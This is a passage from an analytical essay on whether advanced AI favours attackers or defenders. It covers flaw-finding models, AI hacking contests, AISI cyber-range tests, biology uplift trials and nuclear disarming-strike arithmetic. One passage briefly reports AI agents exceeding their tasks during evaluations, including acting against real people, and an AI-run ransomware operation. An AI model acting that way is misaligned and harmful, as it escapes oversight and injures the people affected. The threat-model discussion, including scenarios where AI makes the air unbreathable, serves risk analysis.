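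Finding flaws can leave defenders worse off for a while. Chauvin points out that publishing a patch lets attackers work out what was wrong, which makes anyone who hasn't installed it an easy target. Some industrial equipment cannot receive updates at all. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave partners Mythos to search for flaws. At an early count, developers had fixed only 75 of 530 reported flaws, according to Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*.

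*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, but most software changes constantly. If AI makes both sides thirty times better at searching, each side's effort per flaw in the example rises from 0.1 to 3, and the number of flaws that only the attacker finds falls from 1.7 to 0.9. If AI also helps programmers write thirty times as much code of the same quality, there are 600 flaws, each side's effort per flaw stays at 0.1, and the number that only the attacker finds rises to 52. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that AI coding assistants can also introduce flaws into widely used programs.

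Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model flaws as a queue in which each flaw stays until someone repairs or exploits it. In their example, five new flaws appear in each period, defenders can repair 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06, or 41 per cent. If AI speeds up everything fourfold, including the arrival of flaws, attackers exploit the same proportion, but the number of break-ins per period quadruples to 8.24. If everything except the defenders speeds up, attackers exploit 13.23, or 66 per cent.

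The result would be different if the repair rate rose more than the rate of new flaws. In another of their examples, with 100 new flaws per period, doubling the defenders' capacity from 100 repairs to 200 cuts successful attacks from 6.79 to 0.29. So the outcome depends on whether AI improves code quality and repair speed faster than it increases the amount of code.

Security can also decline despite equal progress when attackers draw in more attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the number of attackers exploiting a flaw as growing until someone repairs it. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if this growth is slower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare capacity for repairs.

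Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attacker attracts others at a rate of 3 a week and attackers leave at a rate of 2, so their number grows at a rate of 1. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 2, twice the attackers' growth rate. If AI triples the rates of recruitment and discovery but attackers leave no faster, growth rises to 9 − 2 = 7 while discovery rises only to 6. Even if defenders have plenty of capacity for repairs, a few flaws that stay hidden for unusually long then attract so many attackers that the average number of attackers becomes infinite.

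No real group of attackers can grow forever, so "infinite" here means only that the damage could rise very sharply. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in each flaw, and the average stays finite.

### Equal progress and a one-sided lead

"Superintelligence favours the attacker" can mean that attackers gain when both sides have it, or that an attacker who has it can defeat a defender who doesn't. These are different claims, and evidence for one may say little about the other. In the 20-flaw example, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows depends on the two efforts as follows:

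| | Defender's effort 0.1 | Defender's effort 0.69 | Defender's effort 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's effort 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Attacker's effort 0.69 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Attacker's effort 3 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 0.9 |

If both sides improve equally, the results follow the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and the attacker's number rises and then falls. If only the attacker improves, the results follow a column downwards, and the attacker always gains. For example, if both sides start at 0.1 and only the attacker reaches 3, it gains more than 17 of the 20 flaws.

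Rivals usually attack and defend at the same time, so a lead helps an actor do both. An actor at 3 facing a rival at 0.69 would have 9.5 exclusive flaws in the rival's copy of the program, while the rival would have 0.5 in the leader's.

But a lead matters less once the weaker side has searched thoroughly. If the defender's search effort is 3, even unlimited effort would raise the attacker's number of exclusive flaws only from 0.9 to 1.0. Suppose the leader always puts in twice the follower's effort. The leader has 3.3 exclusive flaws when the follower's effort is 0.1 and 7.5 when it is 0.69, but only 0.13 when it is 5, so the follower becomes fairly safe even though it never catches up.

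This comforting result assumes that both sides can find the same flaws if they try hard enough. If the program had ten more flaws that only the leader's AI could recognise, the follower couldn't close them however hard it tried.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, expect their approach to modelling the balance to work best for quantitative change, meaning more of an existing capability. The naval race between Britain and Germany to build more dreadnoughts was a quantitative change, while the invention of the dreadnought was a qualitative one. Qualitative change is harder to model because new kinds of force call for new tactics, which armies learn partly by trial and error. The models therefore fit faster flaw-finding fairly well, but they would not fit a weapon that only a superintelligence had thought of.

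### What attackers and defenders have in their favour

The 20-flaw example partly supports the common argument that attackers have the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to find every flaw. Needing only one success delays the defender's advantage a great deal there, but doesn't prevent it. When both sides are at x = 3, the attacker expects only 0.9 exclusive flaws but has a 62 per cent chance of having at least one. That chance falls below 1 per cent when both sides reach about x = 7.6, eleven times the effort at which the attacker's expected number of exclusive flaws peaks.

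The argument is weaker if the attacker needs more than one success. If it has to break through three separate programs of this kind, its chance falls from 62 per cent to 24 per cent at x = 3, and from 13 per cent to 0.2 per cent at x = 5. These figures assume that the three programs' flaws are unrelated, so they don't apply if one stolen password opens all three.

Attackers also choose the time and place. The border model already includes the choice of place, which stops helping attackers once the defender has covered every point. The choice of time is harder to assess. A defender has to stay ready every day, while an attacker can wait for a day when the defences are weak. Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model has only one round. They suspect that more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth.

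Another argument is that destroying something takes less precision than protecting it. A bomb may stop a factory wherever it hits, while the defender has to keep every essential machine working. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each of a hundred independent attacks has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. This is a serious problem for anything irreplaceable, but less so for data, which the owner can easily copy to many places. The ability to destroy a factory is also of little help to an attacker who wants to take it and use it.

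Defenders have the design documents for their own systems and can test every component. Chauvin thinks that severe flaws are often easy to spot by reading the source code. But attackers can read it too if the owner publishes it or they steal it. Research on whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more has been inconclusive.

Defenders can also write software in which whole classes of flaws are impossible. They can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, so nobody has to hunt for violations. Writing such proofs takes a great deal of skilled work, which a superintelligence could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a related proposal to use AI to rewrite large codebases for greater security. But a proof covers only what the specification includes, and it doesn't protect against a faulty chip or an employee who gives away a password.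 Even if proofs made software much safer, attackers could turn to people and hardware.

Defenders as a group also usually have more resources. Everyone who uses a program benefits from the same repair, so Garfinkel and Dafoe treat them all as one defender. This advantage depends on someone paying for the repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that attackers obviously gain if they invest and defenders don't. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* similarly argues that AI tools change the situation only for defenders who can handle the findings and issue repairs.

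Small organisations may be worse off than defenders as a whole. Chauvin argues that many of them have been safe despite weak defences because skilled attackers had better uses for their time. Cheap AI labour would remove that protection, even if many other companies were well defended.

### Does danger attract enough defence?

Defenders can respond to a new threat by spending more. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks that people who predict disaster often overlook this, much as those who predicted collapse after "peak oil" overlooked the substitutes that high prices would make worthwhile.

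Tabarrok concludes that a new weapon usually costs defenders much less than the value of what it could destroy, and that more valuable targets justify more kinds of protection. When accurate rifles let an assassin shoot at a president from half a kilometre away, the Secret Service bought an armoured car and put presidents behind bulletproof glass. Far fewer presidents were killed than the rifle alone would suggest. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner will buy any effective countermeasure that costs less than the carrier.

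This is a good objection to forecasts in which only attackers improve. But as one reader replied on LessWrong, the objection assumes that a cheap enough countermeasure exists. A navy that can't find one may have to stop using carriers near an enemy's coast, which changes what it can defend.

Another reader objected that adjustment takes time. Suppose a countermeasure takes five years to build, and until then there is a 20 per cent chance each year of a successful attack. Even if the countermeasure is cheap, the defender has a 67 per cent chance of losing the target before it is ready. If it takes one year to build, the chance is 20 per cent. Superintelligence might shorten the time needed to design a defence, but it might also shorten the time needed to design the next weapon.

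Speed matters less if the defender can recover and learn from the first attack, as when a country that loses a carrier builds another. But nobody would be left to adapt after the reader's example, an engineered disease that kills everyone. Tabarrok's argument is therefore stronger for repeated, limited losses than for a single loss that ends the contest.

Even successful adjustment can use up a lot of resources. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, so it includes the response that Tabarrok describes. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes very large armies and any war that still breaks out is longer and more destructive. A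 large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars are smaller and quicker, so the states lose less overall.

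## What do past technologies and today's AI systems show?

In the previous section's models, the offence-defence balance can change a lot as both sides improve. Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that in practice it has hardly changed, even during technological revolutions. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

### Six centuries of war deaths

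Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of the share of people who died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. About the same share of people died in war in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and bombers. He adds that the cost of computing has fallen ten-million-fold since the 1970s and the cost of reading a human genome a million-fold. Cyberattacks still haven't overwhelmed the internet, and biological attacks haven't become noticeably more common.

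Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths do not measure the balance. The theory predicts more wars when offence is strong and longer wars when defence is strong. A long war can kill more people than a short one, as the First World War did, so a flat death rate is compatible with a changing balance.

Improvements in medicine also make the graph harder to interpret. One reader of Tabarrok's essay suggested that the effects of deadlier weapons and better treatment may have cancelled out. For example, using invented numbers, if new weapons wounded three times as many people but doctors cut a wounded person's chance of dying from 60 to 20 per cent, the death rate would stay the same.

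Another reader, Ben Stewart, listed technologies that seem to have shifted the balance. Castles helped defenders until cannon could break their walls. Machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War, and tanks later helped attackers. Stewart concluded that Tabarrok's data support the narrower claim that such shifts are not the main influence on how often and how intensely states fight. That seems right, because a graph covering six centuries and the whole world averages over many shifts in opposite directions and over all the reasons states go to war or avoid it.

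O'Keefe suggests looking at territory, since strong offence should let some states absorb others. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 per cent of the world's land. He is 99 per cent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago held far less than 1 per cent. Control of land has become more concentrated, but weapons are only one possible cause. Farming, writing and railways also let governments rule larger areas. Several great empires also broke up in the twentieth century, while weapons were improving quickly.

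In a contest that might end with one winner, the average balance between offence and defence also matters less than the exceptions. O'Keefe points out that a society conquered during a brief period of strong offence gains nothing if defence catches up later. One of Tabarrok's readers estimated that better logistics gave the Mongols an advantage for about sixty years, which was more than enough time for their conquests.

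O'Keefe also sees an upward trend in the death rates of the worst wars. Before 1600 no conflict on the graph killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several did in every century afterwards. Tabarrok says that death rates in later wars stayed close to the range seen between 1400 and 1650, but that period includes all of the Thirty Years' War, whose death rate no other war matched for about 300 years.

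A commenter on O'Keefe's essay suggested that this trend could arise because wars came to involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population but barely affected the world's death rate, because the rest of the world wasn't involved. Suppose ten equally populous regions each lose 4 per cent of their people in one war per century. If they fight in different years, the world never loses more than 0.4 per cent in a year. If they all fight in the same year, it loses 4 per cent, even though the weapons and the century's total deaths are the same. O'Keefe accepted the point. Even so, wars that draw in the whole world at once leave fewer bystanders to form a coalition against the winner.

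The graph contains no full-scale nuclear war either. The writer Gwern, also replying to Tabarrok, noted that perhaps fewer than ten states have ever been able to build the most destructive nuclear weapons that physicists consider possible. None has done so, which is encouraging, but this is a small sample over a short time.

Tabarrok tentatively explains the stability he sees by arguing that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier helps and harms the same people. This might keep two similar rivals equally strong, but they can still destroy each other. As the computer scientist Wei Dai objected, the explanation also fails for someone who wants to destroy the world and has nothing to defend.

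### The same AI model on both sides

War statistics mix the effects of weapons with those of politics, medicine and luck. Software allows cleaner experiments, because researchers can give both sides the same tools and the same target. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such experiments as contests on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. In each contest, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team ran two AI agents for 15 minutes, one to protect its own machine and one to break into the other team's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in May 2025.

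The 46 team runs gave these results:

| | Success rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the rival's machine | 28% | 17–43% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54% | 40–68% |
| Defender also kept all services running | 24% | 14–38% |
| Defender also kept the attacker out | 15% | 8–28% |

On the easiest measure, defenders succeeded 54 per cent of the time and attackers 28 per cent. If their true success rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. But the defending agents often damaged their own services, for example by changing login settings unrelated to the flaw. The defenders' advantage disappears if a successful defence must also keep every service running.

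Forty-six runs are too few to establish the near-parity that Balassone and colleagues describe in the stricter results. The data are compatible with an attack success rate anywhere from 14 percentage points below to 22 points above the rate of successful defence with services running.

The winner also depends on what counts as a successful defence. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines and were kept out of the other 33, or 72 per cent. Only seven of those 33 count as complete defences, because in the other cases the defending agent had repaired nothing or a service had gone down. An owner who only wants to keep intruders out would be fairly satisfied with these results, but a hospital that needs its systems to keep running would not.

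Some features of the contests favoured the defence. Defending agents began with full control of their machines, while attacking agents had only a network address. Real defenders also start with this advantage, but the 15-minute limit gave attackers less time than they usually have. Only one team gained full control of its rival's machine. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents.

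A single experiment with one model cannot show whether the balance shifts as both sides improve. Researchers could test this by repeating the contests with each new generation of models and giving both sides more time.

### Attackers against a fixed defence

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures only their ability to attack. It builds simulated computer networks and asks models to break into them. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in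 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the research systems are separate from the rest of the company. The designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. To succeed, a model had to obtain a credential giving control of the research systems.

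AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in all 23 runs they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models experimented on the network's defences and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run at $429 and its length at 42.6 hours, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

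Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in reality. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, as well as a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that breaking into a network is different from starting inside it.

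The most important difference may be that nobody was defending the network. It had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate test from September 2026, suggests that a model that can enter almost any network when nobody responds to alarms may do much worse against an alert security team. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on tasks that tested finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that tested avoiding detection, it scored 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for Sol. It also failed to break into fully hardened targets.

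Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But many real networks are probably less secure than the simulation. The NCSC thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies.

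Only the attacker improves in these tests. AISI's results are therefore good evidence of what attackers can achieve when they have a lead, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if defenders used equally good models.

A lead in AI might not last long. The NCSC estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are four to six months behind the best models, according to Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*. Defenders who get the best models first would have roughly that long to repair flaws before many more attackers can find them.

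AI systems have already attacked real targets. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that nobody had reported a real cyberattack carried out by AI from start to finish. By July, someone had reported one. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes JadePuffer as the first documented case of a language model running an entire ransomware operation, an attack that locks a victim's files and demands payment. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) also reports several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond their tasks during evaluations, including one in which they acted against real people.

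### Finding flaws is easier than getting rid of them

Defenders have also used AI successfully. In a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that were already there. Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and repaired it before the faulty version reached users. Anthropic claims Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

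Repairs are harder to speed up. In Project Glasswing's early count, developers had repaired only about 14 per cent of the reported flaws, whereas defenders in the 20-flaw example needed to repair more than half. Developers will presumably repair many of the rest eventually, but until then any attacker who finds them can use them.

A repair also protects only those who install it. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone report that just 32 per cent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. They also describe two attacks from 2017 that show the harm such delays can cause.

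The WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, yet the attackers received only about $250,000. Victims lost at least $16,000 for every dollar the attackers gained. An attack that earns so little would still be useful to someone who wanted to weaken a rival rather than make money.

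The American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious software flaw in March 2017 and began installing the fix at once, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application two months later. Equifax did not notice for another 76 days, and the attackers stole the records of about 148 million people. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and a proper inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not acted on it. Better tools for finding flaws would have helped little, because Equifax already knew about this one.

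Like Chauvin, Murphy and Stone argue that cheap AI labour will expose organisations that skilled attackers used to ignore. If one attempt in fifty succeeds and earns a $20,000 ransom, an attempt is worth $400 on average. Attempts that each take $5,000 of a skilled hacker's time would lose money, but at $168 of computing each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, attacking everybody would be profitable. The ransom and success rate are invented, and attackers have other costs, but the example shows how cheaper attacks could multiply the number of victims without any new kind of weapon.

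The NCSC's experience fits this account. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, says AI has not created new ways to attack. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he warns that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect their models to work best for this kind of quantitative change.

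Incident counts cannot show how much of the cyberattack problem AI has caused. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, but these figures don't separate attacks that depended on AI from the rest. Bengio and colleagues note that rising numbers elsewhere may partly reflect better detection. They are uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and think the answer depends partly on who gets access to the models and how much research funding goes to defence.

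Happe and colleagues argue that attackers gain in the short term, because attacks have become cheaper and require less skill, though wider access to good security tools might help defenders later. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, made a similar prediction in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*: a painful period for organisations that cannot use AI for defence, followed by a much better situation overall. Both forecasts resemble offensive-then-defensive scaling. The second phase is still a prediction, but the evidence for the first is fairly good, at least for organisations that are slow to repair their systems.

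### Biology

In biology, most of the evidence is about how AI could help an attacker. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94 per cent of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Researchers have also used AI to design the complete genome of a working virus, although it infects only bacteria. Specialised design tools are widely available, and one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

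Knowing how to do an experiment is different from being able to do it. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory work, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About four people (5.2 per cent) completed the work with AI, and about five (6.6 per cent) without it. This is evidence against a very large effect, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, which are far behind the best models of late 2026.

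Other trials have given mixed results. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier ones found little or no effect, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that resemble acquiring a biological weapon. Researchers usually have to study harmless substitutes for the dangerous work because a realistic experiment might break the law or an international treaty. Some withhold their results for safety reasons. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people more efficient, which trials of novices cannot settle.

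Bengio and colleagues describe no comparable trial of the defence. They list several promising measures, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, earlier detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, and drugs that work against many viruses, but they do not say which side AI favours in biology. Calculating a cost ratio requires the costs of both sides, and the existing trials measure only part of the attacker's.

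Biological defence will probably be slower than software defence. A company can send a software repair to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine needs factories, safety trials and people willing to take it. If cases double every five days early in an outbreak, each month of delay multiplies them by 64. Even if AI could design a vaccine almost instantly, the defence would still be late if production took three months.

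One of Tabarrok's readers, Chris Said, added that an attacker might release hundreds of different viruses, each of which could require its own vaccine. Much therefore depends on whether defenders can find measures that work against any virus. Clean air in public buildings would help against a new airborne disease on the day it appeared, because nobody would need to identify the virus first. This protection works much better once few public buildings lack it.

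Tabarrok's point about cheap genome reading offers limited reassurance. If the chance of a major biological attack were 5 per cent a year, there would be a 36 per cent chance of seeing none in twenty years. The absence of attacks suggests that they are difficult or that few people want to carry them out, but AI could make them easier.

### From today's systems to superintelligence

Even short-term forecasts about AI have gone badly wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy network. AISI had designed the network and often tests models before their release. It had also raised its forecasts of cyber capabilities repeatedly during the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. If specialists can misjudge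 the next few months this badly, extrapolating from their measurements to superintelligence would be little more than guesswork.

Success rates also can't distinguish between two models that both solve Zero Energy in every run, even though the models may differ greatly in ability. Cost and speed still distinguish them, but only on problems that people were able to design. A superintelligence might do the most damage with a method that no designer had thought to include.

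History has a different limitation, which is that both sides in every war were human. O'Keefe argues that an AI system might not have to defend itself against its own weapons. If it made the air unbreathable, people would need sealed buildings to survive, while the system might need no protection. Tabarrok's observation that every attacker is also a defender would then no longer apply.

Two superintelligent systems in conflict might be vulnerable to the same kinds of attack, because both would need chips, electricity and cooling. A weapon that could destroy one system's data centres would usually threaten the other's as well. The systems would be less evenly matched if only one had hidden its hardware or spread it over many places.

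## Could a lead in AI become a decisive military advantage?

In AISI's tests, the newest AI models broke through defences that had stopped older ones. Some writers think a lead in AI could achieve far more, letting one country disarm all its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. That would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

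### From automated research to a disarmed rival

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, and he expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robots would then take over factory work, so the country could produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. It could destroy its rivals' forces while they still had their old weapons. He thinks a lead of one to three years would be enough, or perhaps a few months if AI improved very quickly.

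A short lead matters more when progress is faster. If a century of progress takes ten years, a country two years behind has technology that would normally be 20 years out of date. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a small lead could become decisive even if progress sped up gradually, over several years. Even if the follower stays two years behind, the technological gap widens as progress speeds up.

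The calculation assumes that everything speeds up together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the objection that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Suppose a new weapon now takes ten years of research and ten years of testing and building. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the weapon takes 11 years instead of 20, and a two-year lead is worth less than four years of normal progress. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on AI speeding up testing and production as well as research.

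A decisive advantage also requires the lead to last. A commentary in Lawfare argues that weapons have always spread quickly to countries able to build them, and that AI will spread faster because digital technology is easy to copy. Aschenbrenner himself warned that American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal their methods or even their finished models. If theft cut a two-year lead to three months, the follower's technology would be the equivalent of two and a half years out of date, a gap that rarely decides a war. The follower would still need enough chips and electricity to use what it stole.

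### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

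The 100-hour ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing. Nobody counted the Iraqi dead, and some estimates are well below 20,000. About half of the 292 coalition deaths came from accidents and other causes besides enemy action. The result was still extremely one-sided, but technology was only part of the reason. Stephen Biddle, whose detailed invasion model came up earlier, argued in 1996 that the coalition's weapons were so effective partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as building poor fighting positions.

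The Gulf War is good evidence that a 20-year technological lead can ruin a conventional army in weeks, but much weaker evidence that such a lead would make world domination possible. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power after driving his army out of Kuwait. Controlling a defeated country is harder than destroying its tanks, and the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite an overwhelming technological advantage.

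### How complete must a disarming strike be?

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrents too. He expects that better sensors would find submarines and mobile missiles, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. This is the weakest step in his case, because the leading country would have to remove its rival's second-strike capability almost completely.

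Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about this problem in *Foreign Affairs* and discussed it in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They think deterrence will probably survive. An attacker could try to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight, but none of these is likely to be enough by itself.

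Suppose the rival has 100 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. At least one then gets through 63 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of a hundred attacks. To be 99 per cent sure of stopping all 100, the attacker needs a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. The remaining three did little harm, but three nuclear warheads could have destroyed three cities.

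An attacker does better if it combines a first strike with missile defence. If its rival has 1,000 warheads, it can expect this many to land:

| | Defence stops 50% | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike destroys 90% | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| First strike destroys 99% | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| First strike destroys 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The chance that at least one warhead lands is again 63 per cent if the expected number landing is 1, and about 10 per cent if it is 0.1.

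These figures treat each warhead separately, although many warheads share a submarine. Suppose the 1,000 warheads are on ten submarines, the attacker destroys each submarine with probability 0.98, and its defences stop 95 per cent of the warheads from any that escape. The expected number that land is still 1, but the attacker has an 82 per cent chance of destroying every submarine and an 18 per cent chance of retaliation in which five or six warheads land on average. A new detection method that works against one submarine may work against all of them, so complete success is more likely than the simple calculation suggests, although a single unforeseen countermeasure could also save them all.

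Strategists disagree about how much of an enemy's nuclear arsenal a first strike must destroy to be worthwhile. Winter-Levy says most academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. American policymakers, however, have long seen losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. AI could therefore change what a government is willing to risk well before it makes destroying an entire arsenal possible.

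*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the risk. If an attack costs I, retaliation costs D, and the attack prevents retaliation with probability π, the prize has to be worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With made-up losses of 10 from the attack and 1,000 from retaliation, the prize has to exceed 1,020 if π is 0.5, about 122 if π is 0.9, and about 20 if π is 0.99. Suppose an AI system estimates a 0.99 chance of success, but the president thinks there is an even chance that enemy decoys have fooled it and the real figure is 0.1. The average is 0.545, so the prize has to exceed about 850. A rival can therefore gain a lot of protection by making the attacker doubt its information. The attacker has no good way to remove that doubt, because it cannot rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine.

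### Submarines and mobile missiles

To disarm a country that has missile submarines, an attacker would have to find all those at sea and destroy them almost simultaneously. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that may pick up their wakes.

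The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, rather than physical limits, has so far prevented a disarming strike. He imagines large fleets of radar satellites, satellites with lasers that could detect a motionless submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones that would follow each submarine once the satellites had found it.

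Countries with submarines could respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could also keep their submarines near home, where their own sensors and ships can protect them. Ten submarines and 90 convincing decoys would give an attacker a hundred objects to follow and destroy. Neither side could be sure in advance whether a decoy that fools today's analysts would fool a superintelligence. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, but that would be less reassuring if AI fitted a century of progress into that time.

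Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges or nets. AI is well suited to finding the trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite data than its analysts can examine, and photographs of the trucks are easy to obtain for training a model.

AI would only have to find each truck's approximate position, because an attacker can bombard the whole area where the truck might be. Suppose a truck drives at 50 km/h and the attacker's missiles arrive 30 minutes after its satellites lose sight of the truck. The truck could be anywhere within 25 km. If each warhead destroys trucks within 5 km, covering that circle takes at least 25 warheads. Pimpale thinks submarines could cut the delay to ten minutes by firing from 2,000 km away on a low path. The truck could then have gone only about 8 km, and six warheads would be enough.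 If the truck drives twice as fast, the 30-minute attack needs at least 100 warheads.

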